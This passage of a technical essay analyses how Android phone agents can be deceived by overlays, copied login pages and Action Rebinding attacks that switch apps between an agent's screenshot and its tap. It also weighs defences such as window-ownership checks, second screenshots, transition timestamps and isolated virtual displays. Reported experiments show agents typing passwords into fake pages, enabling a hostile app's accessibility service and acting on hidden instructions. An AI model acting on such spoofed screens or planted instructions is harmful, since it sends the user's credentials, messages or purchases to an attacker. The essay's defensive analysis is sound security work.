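The argument is stronger for the specific distinction Zhang and colleagues have in mind, between a genuine system dialog and an app's overlay. Both can appear as system windows, so the window type doesn't distinguish them. The package name might, but only if Android prevents an app from reporting a false one. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent keep a list of the apps it expects to use in each task. That list would also depend on reliable package names, so the suggestion seems inconsistent with the claim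 that no trustworthy interface exists.

The table compares what the list and the accessibility tree reveal in four cases.

| Window above the real app | On the window list? | Type | What happens to the real app's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay that takes touches | Yes | System | Those under the overlay are marked invisible |
| Overlay that lets touches through | No, unless it has focus | None, if omitted | Almost all stayed readable in Coati's test |
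| Copied login page that fills the screen as an activity | Yes | Application | The whole window normally drops off the list |
| Harmless chat head drawn as an overlay | Yes | System | Those under the chat head are marked invisible |

The copied login page is the hardest case to detect from the fields that Android writes. Like the real page, it is an application window at the front of the screen with the input focus, and its title and elements can also match. An agent can therefore tell the two apart only by the package name. An agent that never reads that name would have no more reason to doubt the page than one that works from screenshots.

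The chat head and the hostile overlay can be the same type of window and affect the elements beneath them in the same way, although their size and position may differ. The agent could use a package name to identify the app that drew each window, but not to determine whether the user wanted that window there.

It is still uncertain how well these fields would protect an agent in practice. Zhang and colleagues propose their list of expected apps but report no test of it, and Deivasigamani and colleagues leave their record of text sources for future work. Wu and colleagues' combined defences reduced attacks, but the results don't show how much the interface's structure contributed.

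## Agents that cannot see the windows

An agent may lack window information because its developer never requested it from Android, the app on the screen exposes no useful elements, the app or Android withholds the data, or the agent receives only an image. Better programming solves only some of these problems. Google, and reportedly ByteDance, have built agents that work on a separate display. If other apps can't draw there, it matters less whether the agent can identify a window's owner.

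### Agents that never ask

Agents such as AppAgent and Open-AutoGLM take only screenshots over ADB, although Zhang and colleagues describe fetching the interface's structure as an optional part of the same step. ADB also gives access to WindowManager's records, so the developers could have added window information without asking the user for anything new.

Google seems to have made a similar choice in an early prototype. In 2025, it demonstrated an agent from Project Astra, its experimental assistant, that found a document on an Android phone and then searched YouTube. According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature* (2025), the prototype captured the screen through Android's screen-recording interface and used accessibility access to send taps and swipes. Because the prototype already had that access, Google could probably have given it the window list by changing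 one configuration setting.

Screenshots are attractive because every app produces a picture, whatever tools its developer used. Extra data doesn't help unless the agent checks it. For example, MobA had the interface's structure but still typed the password into the copied WeChat page.

### Apps without readable elements

Some apps give an agent little to read even when it queries the accessibility tree. A game may draw its whole interface as one picture, so the tree has a single unlabelled element where a player sees a dozen buttons. Ying and colleagues' Coati reads such screens with its vision model. If an otherwise ordinary screen has only a few unlabelled elements, Coati runs text recognition on those alone.

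Web content is less of a problem in Chrome. The documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, describes a component that builds a virtual accessibility tree for each tab, so an agent can often read a web page much as it reads an ordinary app.

In all these cases, the agent should usually still be able to read which app owns the window. Android Developers describes the screen as a collection of windows, each with its own tree of elements. A game without labelled buttons should therefore still have its own entry in the window list and a root element with a package name.

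An agent could detect another app's window over a game's purchase button even if it couldn't read the button. However, it couldn't then confirm the price by comparing the picture with the app's own text.

### Elements that apps hide from agents

An app can also deliberately hide parts of its interface. Developers can mark any element, such as a password field, as accessibilityDataSensitive, which stops accessibility services from reading or operating it unless they declare themselves accessibility tools. Screen readers qualify as accessibility tools, but general-purpose agents do not. In a post about Android 16, Google presents the setting as a defence against malware that uses accessibility access to read passwords and inject touches.

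Google's documents differ on which Android version introduced this protection. The post and the tapjacking guide from Android Developers both link it to Android 16, although the guide gives the API level as 16, which is a version from 2012. But Google's *API Diff Specification* (2023) lists the methods for setting and checking it as additions in API level 34, which is Android 14. That list is better evidence of when the setting first existed. Android 16 may have strengthened it, perhaps by blocking more kinds of injected taps, but neither the post nor the guide describes such a change.

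Many developers may have turned the setting on without knowing it. By default, Android decides automatically whether an element is sensitive. Microsoft's *View.AccessibilityDataSensitiveAuto Field*, which reproduces Android's documentation for users of Microsoft's programming tools, gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The element uses touch filtering.
- Another element that contains it is sensitive.

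The second condition means that the setting spreads. A developer whose programming question was republished on coderapp.vercel.app had noticed that some apps turn on touch filtering for an entire window, and asked why a defence against tapjacking affected accessibility events. The answer quotes the Android code responsible. In that code, an explicit choice overrides the automatic one, so a developer can keep touch filtering while leaving the element readable.

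### The protected payment button

If a bank turns on touch filtering for its Pay button to guard against tapjacking and changes nothing else, Android 14 and later also hide the button from an agent that runs as an ordinary accessibility service. The agent may still see the button in a screenshot, but it can't read the label from the accessibility tree or click the button directly.

This result is awkward because a direct click would have reached the bank even through a transparent overlay. The agent must now tap a point on the picture, and an overlay can intercept that tap. On Android 16, the tap may not work at all. According to Android Developers, the setting protects against injected clicks, but the guide doesn't specify whether that includes taps at chosen coordinates.

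The agent may lose more information if the bank filters touches for the whole window. The root element, where the agent reads the package name, would then be sensitive too, so the agent might be unable to tell which app owns the window. The window should still be listed, since its layer and touchable region don't come from the elements inside it. A copy of the bank's page need not use the setting, so the agent could find that it can read all of the copy but nothing on the genuine page. It can't assume that a blank page is genuine either, because a hostile app can hide its own elements in the same way.

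These problems will probably be most common on the screens where it matters most which app owns a window. Google recommends touch filtering or accessibilityDataSensitive for login pages, payment flows and any screen with personal or financial data. In Google's post, Vladimir Kozhevnikov, an engineer at the financial company Revolut, welcomed the new accessibilityDataSensitive setting because Revolut had been maintaining its own protection against accessibility malware.

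Google has good reason to treat agents this way, because an agent and a password stealer request the same access and Android can't distinguish them by the request. The restriction may not affect agents running on a connected computer, because Google describes it only for apps with accessibility permission. A developer could test this by marking a button as sensitive and checking whether it still appears in the structure that ADB returns.

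### Limits on agents with accessibility access

Google also restricts which agents can use accessibility access. *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps on Google's Play Store from using this access to plan and carry out actions autonomously, but still allows fixed "if this happens, do that" rules written by a person. The current wording, announced in *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* (2025), took effect on January 28, 2026. Google described the change as a clarification of existing rules and argued that autonomous actions could change a user's settings without permission or get around Android's privacy controls.

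Verified accessibility tools are exempt from the ban if they act autonomously to help people with disabilities. Google doesn't extend this exemption to a voice-activated assistant for the general public, even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments. An agent such as Coati plans its own actions and serves a general audience, so the ban appears to cover it.

The ban is a store rule, not a technical barrier, and users can install apps from other sources. But a developer can't get around it by labelling an agent as an accessibility tool. According to Google's post on Android 16, Play will reject an app that falsely makes this claim, and Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, will block it on users' phones.

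Advanced Protection, a stricter Android security mode that users must turn on, may go further. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) described a feature in testing that stops users from giving accessibility access to apps that aren't accessibility tools and revokes it from those that already have it. Google had turned the restriction on by the second beta of Android 17, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* and heise online's *Android 17*. These reports cover test versions, so the final release may differ.

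For those people, the mode would stop an installed agent from reading the window list. It would also hinder some attackers. For example, the hostile app in the WeChat test would have lost its accessibility access unless it passed as an accessibility tool.

### Remote and streamed phones

An agent can also control a phone remotely, and it may still have access to more than an image of the screen. *How to Run Android in a Sandbox*, a guide from Freestyle, a company that rents out virtual machines, describes an Android 15 emulator that a person watches in a web browser while an agent controls it through ADB. The agent has the same connection it would have to a phone on the desk.

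App streaming is more restrictive. The Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes a phone running an app on a virtual display, which exists only in software. A second device, such as a tablet, can then operate the app, and the phone replays each touch at the same coordinates. In a sample program from the project, the second device only shows the picture it receives. An agent on that device could not find out which windows produced the picture, however well its developer had programmed it.

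The phone could send more, because streaming a display doesn't have to remove its window information. sallyyuen's *Add AccessibilityDisplayProxy and register/unregister methods* let privileged apps read and operate the interface on one streamed display, originally for Android apps shown on Chromebooks. sallyyuen's *Expose more SystemAPI methods on AccessibilityDisplayProxy* then added a method for getting the display's windows. Ordinary developers can't use this method to restore the missing information.

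### What built-in agents receive

Google's main framework for built-in agents also uses a virtual display. In Google's *Android Computer Control*, a preinstalled assistant asks to operate up to six apps, one after another. Android asks the user for permission and runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant uses screenshots of that display to decide which taps, swipes and text to send. It can also hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment.

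Few assistants can use Google's Computer Control framework. According to Google's *VirtualDeviceManager* reference page, an assistant must be the user's current default and be on a list of approved agents. A separate list determines which apps it may operate. Computer Control doesn't rely on an accessibility service, so Google Play's ban on autonomous actions through such services and the accessibilityDataSensitive attribute don't seem to affect it. Independent developers therefore face limits on accessibility access and can't use Google's replacement for it.

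This privileged access apparently doesn't include a window list. Komsiyski's *ComputerControl display creation and screenshot API* adds a method that gives the assistant an image of the display's current content. utzcoz (2026), who analysed the framework's source code, lists the assistant's other actions during a session, such as launching an app, tapping, typing and going back. None of them returns the windows or their owners. The assistant knows which app it launched, but it can't use the documented methods to check whether that app drew what it now sees.

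Android could probably supply this information with little extra work. The e Foundation's *Move CC extensions to frameworks/base/libs* shows Google's Computer Control library giving each session a connection to Android's accessibility system. utzcoz explains that the library used sallyyuen's proxy to detect when the screen had stopped changing, a method Google has since marked as outdated. The same proxy can also list windows. Android also tracks which apps are running on the agent's display and reports them to the home-screen app so that it can show the user which apps are being automated.

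The model that makes the decisions may receive even less information about windows than the assistant on the phone. 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* reports that cloud processing determines where the phone should scroll, tap and type. Google doesn't disclose whether the phone sends window information along with the picture of the screen.

### Isolation as a substitute for checking owners

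If Android let only the apps needed for a task appear on the agent's display, the agent would have much less reason to check which app owned the front window. A fake WeChat page might open on the user's screen while the agent kept working in the real WeChat. The user's screen dimmer and chat bubbles would also stay off the agent's display, so the agent wouldn't have to distinguish them from an attack.

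How closely Computer Control matches this description depends partly on a setting in its code. Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, created three versions.

| Policy | Apps whose activities may appear on the agent's display |
|---|---|
| None | Every app except the one that shows Android's permission prompts |
| Relaxed | The apps chosen for the task, and any app that the user can't launch from the home screen |
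| Strict | Only the apps chosen for the task |

The strict policy should block a login page that a hostile app opens as an activity. The relaxed policy would still allow one from an app with no entry on the home screen. Without a policy, almost any app's activity could appear on the agent's display, though an activity normally opens on the display where the app that launched it is running. In all three cases, Android keeps its permission prompts off the agent's display, so a hostile app can't use the agent to approve one there.

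Google doesn't specify in its public documents which policy phones use. The source code isn't reliable evidence, because utzcoz found a limit of five simultaneous sessions in it, while Google's guide allows only one.

It is also unclear whether other apps can draw overlays on the agent's display. Ramin's policies control activities and don't mention overlays. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Recommended practices*, only the owner of a display marked as private can add windows to it, and an attempt by another app causes a security error. The project's *Activity launch policy* also mentions limits on adding windows to virtual displays but gives few details. Komsiyski's code describes the agent's display as trusted, but that is a different property and doesn't establish whether the display is private.

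Google's statements to users don't establish whether Gemini is protected from spoofed screens. In *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google says that Gemini runs apps in a "secure, virtual window" and therefore can't access the rest of the phone. This promise covers which apps the agent can reach. That protection would also require limiting which apps can reach the agent's display, which Google doesn't explicitly promise.

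If an overlay got through, Android's touch defences might still help. utzcoz found that the agent's taps enter Android through a virtual touchscreen, so the checks for obscured touches probably apply to them. But as with any other agent, the warning would go to the app that received the tap.

### Attacks that isolation leaves open

A separate display doesn't protect the agent from the apps it is meant to use. A false message in a delivery app is part of that app, so it would appear on the display even under the strict policy. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that instructions hidden in an app's content could make Gemini place an order or change a delivery address. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google says it is building new safeguards against such instructions but doesn't describe how they work.

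A session can also include several apps, so one app in the task could imitate another's login page. Google's list of approved apps makes this less likely, but how much it helps depends on how well Google vets the apps.

The user may face spoofed screens too. According to Google's help page, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over when a task requires a password, payment details or a final purchase. This could have prevented the WeChat deception, because the agent would never have typed the password. But the user watches the agent through a live view on the phone's ordinary screen, or moves the app back there, and other apps can draw on that screen. The most sensitive steps may therefore move from the isolated display to the shared one. utzcoz found that the dialogs for approving an agent use touch filtering, so Google has protected at least part of this process.

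An agent can avoid these problems by not using the screen. Android's AppFunctions let an app offer specific actions that an assistant can request directly. On Samsung's Galaxy S26, for example, Gemini can ask the Gallery app for pictures of a cat and show them in its own interface. According to utzcoz, the assistant identifies the app by its package name, and Android passes the request to that app. Because the assistant doesn't tap or read the app's screen, an overlay can't intercept its taps or falsify what it sees. But this works only if the app's developer has added the function, and Computer Control exists largely because most apps don't have one.

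### ByteDance's agent

ByteDance's Doubao assistant, built into the Nubia M153 phone, appears to use a similar separate display. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), a study of how apps detect agents, reports that Doubao reads the screen with a vision model and has a system permission to inject taps. *Inside the AI Phone*, a technical analysis republished on besthub.dev, adds that Doubao works in the background on a virtual screen with its own input focus. Every three to five seconds, the phone sends an image of about 250 kilobytes to ByteDance's servers, which return a command of about one kilobyte, such as to tap or type.

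If that analysis is correct, the model on ByteDance's servers works from pictures, even though the software on the phone has unusually high privileges. The republished analysis is a weaker source than Google's documents or source code, and both accounts come from outside ByteDance. They don't establish whether another app can draw on the virtual screen or whether Doubao's software on the phone checks which app owns a window before tapping it.

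## When the window changes between observation and tap

An agent that reads the whole window list can still press a button in the wrong app, because the list describes the screen at the moment Android produced it. The model then takes several seconds to decide what to do. If the agent captures the screen at time T₀ and taps at time T₁, then

observation-to-action gap = T₁ − T₀.

The delay between observation and tap can cause unintended actions even without an attacker. In an example from *Mind the Gap*, an agent has decided to send a message, but a phone call comes in while the model is reasoning. The call screen replaces the messaging app, and the agent's tap answers the call.

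### Action Rebinding

*Mind the Gap*, a CCS 2026 paper, shows that a hostile app can cause such mix-ups on purpose. In an Action Rebinding attack, the user asks the agent to do something in an app they don't know is hostile. The app shows an ordinary screen, and the agent plans an ordinary tap. Between the agent's observation and its tap, the hostile app brings a different, genuine app to the front, and the tap presses a button there.

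The researchers built the attack into an open-source notes app and tested six agents on a Pixel phone with Android 15. The 15 tasks included sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and buying something online. The table shows how many attacks each agent carried out, leaving out one purchase task that two of the agents couldn't perform. Each gap is an average over three tasks, with ten trials of each.

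| Agent | Average gap, by task | Reads the interface tree | How it aims a tap | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96 to 15.43 s | No | Coordinates | 15 of 15 |
| Droidrun | 10.95 to 11.98 s | Yes | Centre of an element | 15 of 15 |
| mobile-use | 9.90 to 11.19 s | Yes | Coordinates or an element | 14 of 14 |
| mobiagent | 5.50 to 5.58 s | Yes | Coordinates | 13 of 14 |
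| AutoGLM | 4.18 to 5.18 s | No | Coordinates | 13 of 15 |
| AppAgent | Not reported | Yes | Centre of an element | 10 of 15 |

The researchers report that redirecting a single tap worked every time with all six agents, though they don't give the number of trials. The failures came in tasks that needed more than a single redirected tap. AutoGLM, for example, didn't uninstall an app, because Android requires confirmation after the first tap. AppAgent's five failures were all in tasks that needed several redirected taps.

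The hostile app could redirect a single tap without any permission that Android classes as dangerous. Some of the longer attacks used notifications, and the security scanner MobSF flagged the app's request to send them as dangerous. None of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal flagged the app, which is unsurprising because opening another app is normal behaviour and the hostile app contained no code for sending messages or deleting files.

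A check for overlays would find nothing either, because the window that receives the tap belongs to the genuine app and nothing covers it. Android therefore wouldn't set an obscured-touch flag or block the touch. The screenshot was accurate when the agent took it, and Android's record of the front window is correct both before and after the switch, but the agent acts on the earlier record.

The attack requires the user to install the hostile app and send the agent into it. The hostile app is therefore in the foreground when it opens the other one, so Android's limits on opening activities from the background don't help. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily resist the attack, because the model's decision was reasonable for the screen it saw. A faster model would leave less time for the switch, but safety measures that make an agent reason for longer would leave more.

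Attacks with several steps give the agent more chances to notice, because the screenshot it takes after the first redirected tap shows the other app. The researchers tested this with a dialog asking for permission to delete files. The agents accepted the dialog in only 1 of 60 trials when the hostile app's screen had been unrelated to deletion, but in 34 of 60 when that screen had made deletion seem part of the task. Only AutoGLM's rate rose from 0% to 100%, though the paper's introduction describes the overall result that way.

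Once the hostile app had opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often enabled the app's service themselves without further redirection, apparently reasoning that the app needed it.

### Tying a tap to one app

*Mind the Gap* attributes this problem partly to how Android delivers input. It argues that agents have no mechanism for binding an action to a particular app or element, so a tap goes to whatever is at its coordinates when it arrives. This describes the tested agents fairly well, but it is too strong as a claim about what Android allows. The paper's background section lists binding to an interface component as one of two ways agents act, and cites Droidrun and AppAgent as examples.

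The paper's comparison of agent designs helps to explain the contradiction. Droidrun and AppAgent choose an element from the interface tree but then tap the coordinates of its centre, so Android receives only a position on the screen. Four of the six agents read the tree and had the information to tie the action to an element, but at least three of them didn't use it that way. The fourth, mobile-use, can choose either coordinates or an element, and the paper doesn't specify which it used during the attacks.

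A click requested directly on an element should behave differently. In Chromium's copy of the Android 7.1 code, the window that contains the element handles the request, and nothing happens if that window has stopped or the element is no longer showing. In an Action Rebinding attack, the click would either reach the hostile app's own harmless-looking button or fail. This code is old, and the study didn't test direct clicks separately, so a developer should confirm the behaviour on a current phone.

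Research on web browsers offers some support. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on web pages that changed while the agent was planning. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changed, for instance when a subscription pop-up appeared over a link. Three agents, which acted on page elements, passed all five of these cases. The other seven failed all five, including every agent that clicked at screen coordinates. One of these, Midscene, read the page's structure but still clicked by coordinates.

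Acting on elements didn't help when the right element stayed in place but its meaning changed. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent read it. All ten agents failed in cases of this kind. On a phone, a direct click on a bank's Confirm button would still reach the bank, even if the bank had updated the amount since the agent last looked.

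Android can also restrict an ordinary tap to a specified app. Android's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* added a mode in which software-generated input succeeds only if the receiving window belongs to that app, identified by its user ID. In the e Foundation's copy of the code, the dispatcher compares the requested user ID with that of the window's owner before sending the event, and does not send it if they differ.

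An agent that could use this mode could ask Android to deliver a tap only to the notes app, and the tap would fail if a shopping app had taken its place. The same condition should keep the agent's input out of the copied WeChat page, because that page belongs to another app. But Google added the mode for software tests that may send input only to their own app. The system and the shell, which runs ADB commands, have permission to inject input. An agent connected through ADB can therefore inject taps, but Google's description doesn't mention a way for it to choose the target app. An ordinary accessibility service doesn't have the permission.

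### Checking which app is in front

Zhang and colleagues propose two checks that agents could make without changes to Android. In the first, the agent compares the foreground activity before and after each action. If the activity is unexpected, the agent takes a new screenshot and reconsiders. In the second, the agent keeps a list of the apps it expects to use in each task. The researchers didn't test either check.

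If the agent first checks the foreground activity after it has tapped, it may find that it has already sent a text message from the wrong app. To stop the tap, it has to record the foreground activity when it takes the screenshot and check again just before tapping. In an Action Rebinding attack, the two checks would show different apps.

This comparison wouldn't have caught the copied WeChat page in time, even though Zhang and colleagues propose the checks for that attack. The copy was on screen both when the agent took its screenshot and when it typed, so both records would have shown the hostile app. The list of expected apps is the better defence here, if Android reports the package name reliably. Neither check would detect an ordinary overlay, because the foreground activity would stay the same.

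A list of expected apps could also block a lot of legitimate work. In the closest test, Ahn and Lee (2026, *From Observations to Authorized Actions*) modified Android to block an agent's messages if the agent had read content from an app outside a trusted list in the previous 60 seconds. Two small models tried to send the attacker's message in all 19 attack trials, and the system blocked every one. It also blocked all 20 harmless messages attempted after reading untrusted content, and the record of an untrusted app could carry over into the next task.

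Ahn and Lee's rule is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues suggest because it depends on what the agent has recently read as well as which app is in front. An agent checking only the front window could read a message from an unlisted app and still reply from a listed one. But that agent would have a similar problem whenever a task legitimately led to a new app, such as from a shop to a payment app the user hadn't mentioned. A longer list would cause fewer interruptions but give an attacker more apps to redirect a tap to.

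*Mind the Gap* raises a different objection, based on its finding that restricting an agent to certain apps made the attack easier to repeat. When an app outside the permitted set appeared, the agent treated this as an error and took the most direct route back, usually reopening the app it had been using. That was the hostile app, which could then repeat the attack. The paper illustrates this behaviour but gives no figures for how much the restriction helped the attacker.

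This finding casts more doubt on the agent's ability to recover from a redirected tap than on refusing the tap in the first place. The restriction seems to have affected what the agent did after it saw the wrong app in a new screenshot, when the redirected tap had already landed. If the agent had checked the foreground app just before tapping and found the wrong one, it could have withheld the tap, and the attacker would have gained nothing from that attempt.

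Refusing the tap is not enough if the agent always goes back and tries again, because each retry gives the attacker another opportunity. In the tests of longer attacks, which were run without this restriction, Droidrun, Mobile-Agent-v3 and mobiagent returned to the hostile app every time, and AutoGLM and mobile-use did so in 45.7% of cases. An agent could instead stop after an unexplained change of app and tell the user what happened. A phone call would sometimes interrupt a task this way, but a call is a reasonable time to pause.

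### Looking again just before the tap

The best measurements of a check immediately before acting come from desktop computers. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) first timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in ten tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The gap between observation and action averaged 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23), similar to the gaps on Android.

Xu's system takes a second screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons:

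- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the planned click with the same square in the first screenshot. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and cancels the click if the score is below 0.92.
- It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- It compares the lists of open windows and looks for new ones with words such as "security" or "alert" in their titles.

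The table gives the results for five kinds of change, with separate trials for each column.

| Change after the first screenshot | Clicks redirected without the check | Changes caught by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A banner in the corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A warning dialog in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A window that fills the screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A hidden window that rises over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
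| A transparent element inside the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The check added less than 0.1 seconds to each action. It worked very well against changes that people could see, although the banners and dialogs wouldn't have redirected the agent's clicks anyway. It failed against the transparent element because the two screenshots were nearly identical and the element was part of a page in a window that was already open. The check caught the element once, but only because an animation in the browser had changed enough pixels to cancel the click.

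Xu repeated the tests with GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. The check missed one full-screen window in 45 trials with Qwen. In that trial, the model took 35.2 seconds to act and the hostile window had closed itself after 30, so it was no longer there to detect or tap. The paper gives the detection rate as 99.3%, but 44 out of 45 is 97.8%.

The accidental detection also casts some doubt on the reported absence of false alarms. Xu saw none in 30 harmless trials, but the animation shows that ordinary activity can exceed the 0.2% limit. The limit would be very tight on a phone. The Pixel 4's screen is 1,080 by 2,280 pixels, so

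0.002 × 1,080 × 2,280 ≈ 4,925 pixels,

which is a square about 70 pixels wide. A late-loading picture or a new chat bubble could easily change that much, and a playing video would change far more. Xu recommends adjusting the limits for each desktop system with about 30 harmless trials, and phones would probably need at least as much adjustment.

The basic method should still work on Android. Replacing a notes app with a shopping app changes most of the screen, so a second screenshot should expose nearly all Action Rebinding attacks. It should also catch late pop-ups like those in Wu and colleagues' tests. It wouldn't catch a fake login page that was already open at the first screenshot, because nothing would have changed by the second.

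Window information would probably be more useful on Android than it was in Xu's study. Comparing window lists on the desktop did not reveal the hidden window that rose over the button, because that window had been on the list all along. Android builds its accessibility list from visible windows, so a window that was hidden at first should appear as a new entry. The list may also include a transparent overlay that takes touches, even when the screenshots match. An agent that compared both screenshots and window lists would therefore cover more cases than one that compared only one of them. Both comparisons would still miss a transparent element inside an app's own page, as they did on the desktop.

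### When a window last moved

Comparing two window lists doesn't reveal a window that opened and closed between them. Since Android 14, each entry in the list has included the time of the window's last transition. Android Developers defines a transition as a change in the window's bounds. ryanlwlin explains in *Add transition timestamp to AccessibilityWindowInfo* that the timestamp was added to let developers decide for themselves when a window counts as stable. The code also gives a new time to any window that wasn't on the previous list.

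An agent could use this to test whether its screenshot is out of date. It would note the phone's clock when it captured the screen, then read the list again before tapping and refuse to tap if

transition time of the window at the tap point > T₀.

Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of the notes app when the phone's clock reads 100 seconds, and a shopping app comes to the front at 104. When the agent is ready to tap at 111, the shopping app's window will have a transition time of about 104. The agent would know that this window had appeared or moved since the screenshot, even without an earlier window list to compare. If the shopping app has left the screen by 111, the notes app's window might have a new transition time because it left the list and returned.

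The transition time has several blind spots:

- It doesn't change when an app redraws the contents of a window that stays in place, so a bank could change the amount on a payment page without affecting it.
- It would probably stay the same if two listed windows only swapped places in the stack, so the agent should compare their layer numbers too.
- A fake page that opened before the screenshot would have an earlier time and pass the test.

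Harmless changes would also trigger the check, such as an app's window shrinking to make room for the keyboard. The number is meaningless on older phones because Google's compatibility library returns 0 there, according to Android Developers. An agent that treated 0 as an early time would conclude that every window was stable.

A newer method, refresh, updates an entry the agent already has and reports whether its window still exists. Android Developers lists it as added in version 36.1, a later release of Android 16's programming interface. It could help an agent notice that the window it planned to use had closed. But the notes app's window might still exist behind another app, so a successful refresh wouldn't show that the window was still in front.

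### The interval that remains

All these checks shorten the dangerous interval without removing it. If the agent makes its last check at time T_c, a window can still change between then and the tap, so

remaining interval = T₁ − T_c.

Jiang and colleagues measured this interval for a similar check in a web browser. Their system monitored the page during planning and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. It prevented every failure in 14 cases, each run ten times, while warning the model to be careful had no effect. About 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, compared with a typical planning time of 10 seconds, which is about 77 times as long.

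They argue that an attacker could hardly hit such a short interval, because planning time varies unpredictably. The timing may be more predictable on Android. *Mind the Gap* found the gaps stable enough to predict, and mobiagent's averages for its three tasks differed by less than a tenth of a second. But averages don't show how much individual taps vary, and a gap of a fraction of a second is much harder to hit than one of several seconds.

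The remaining interval could also be longer for an agent that runs on a connected computer. Zhang and colleagues measured 50 to 500 milliseconds between a phone finishing saving a screenshot and the computer starting to collect it. A check using that screenshot would be out of date before the comparison started. An accessibility service on the phone avoids this transfer. Reading the window list should also be quicker than comparing images, but nobody seems to have published timings for either on Android.

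An interval remains between the agent's check and its tap because they are separate requests. Android keeps running apps and moving windows during that interval, and an ordinary agent can't freeze the screen while it decides. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should let an agent submit an action with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. Android's mode for sending input to a specified app already works much like this. The dispatcher checks the window's owner as part of delivering the tap, so another app can't intervene between the two. However, this checks only the owner, and the intended app could still have changed what its button does.
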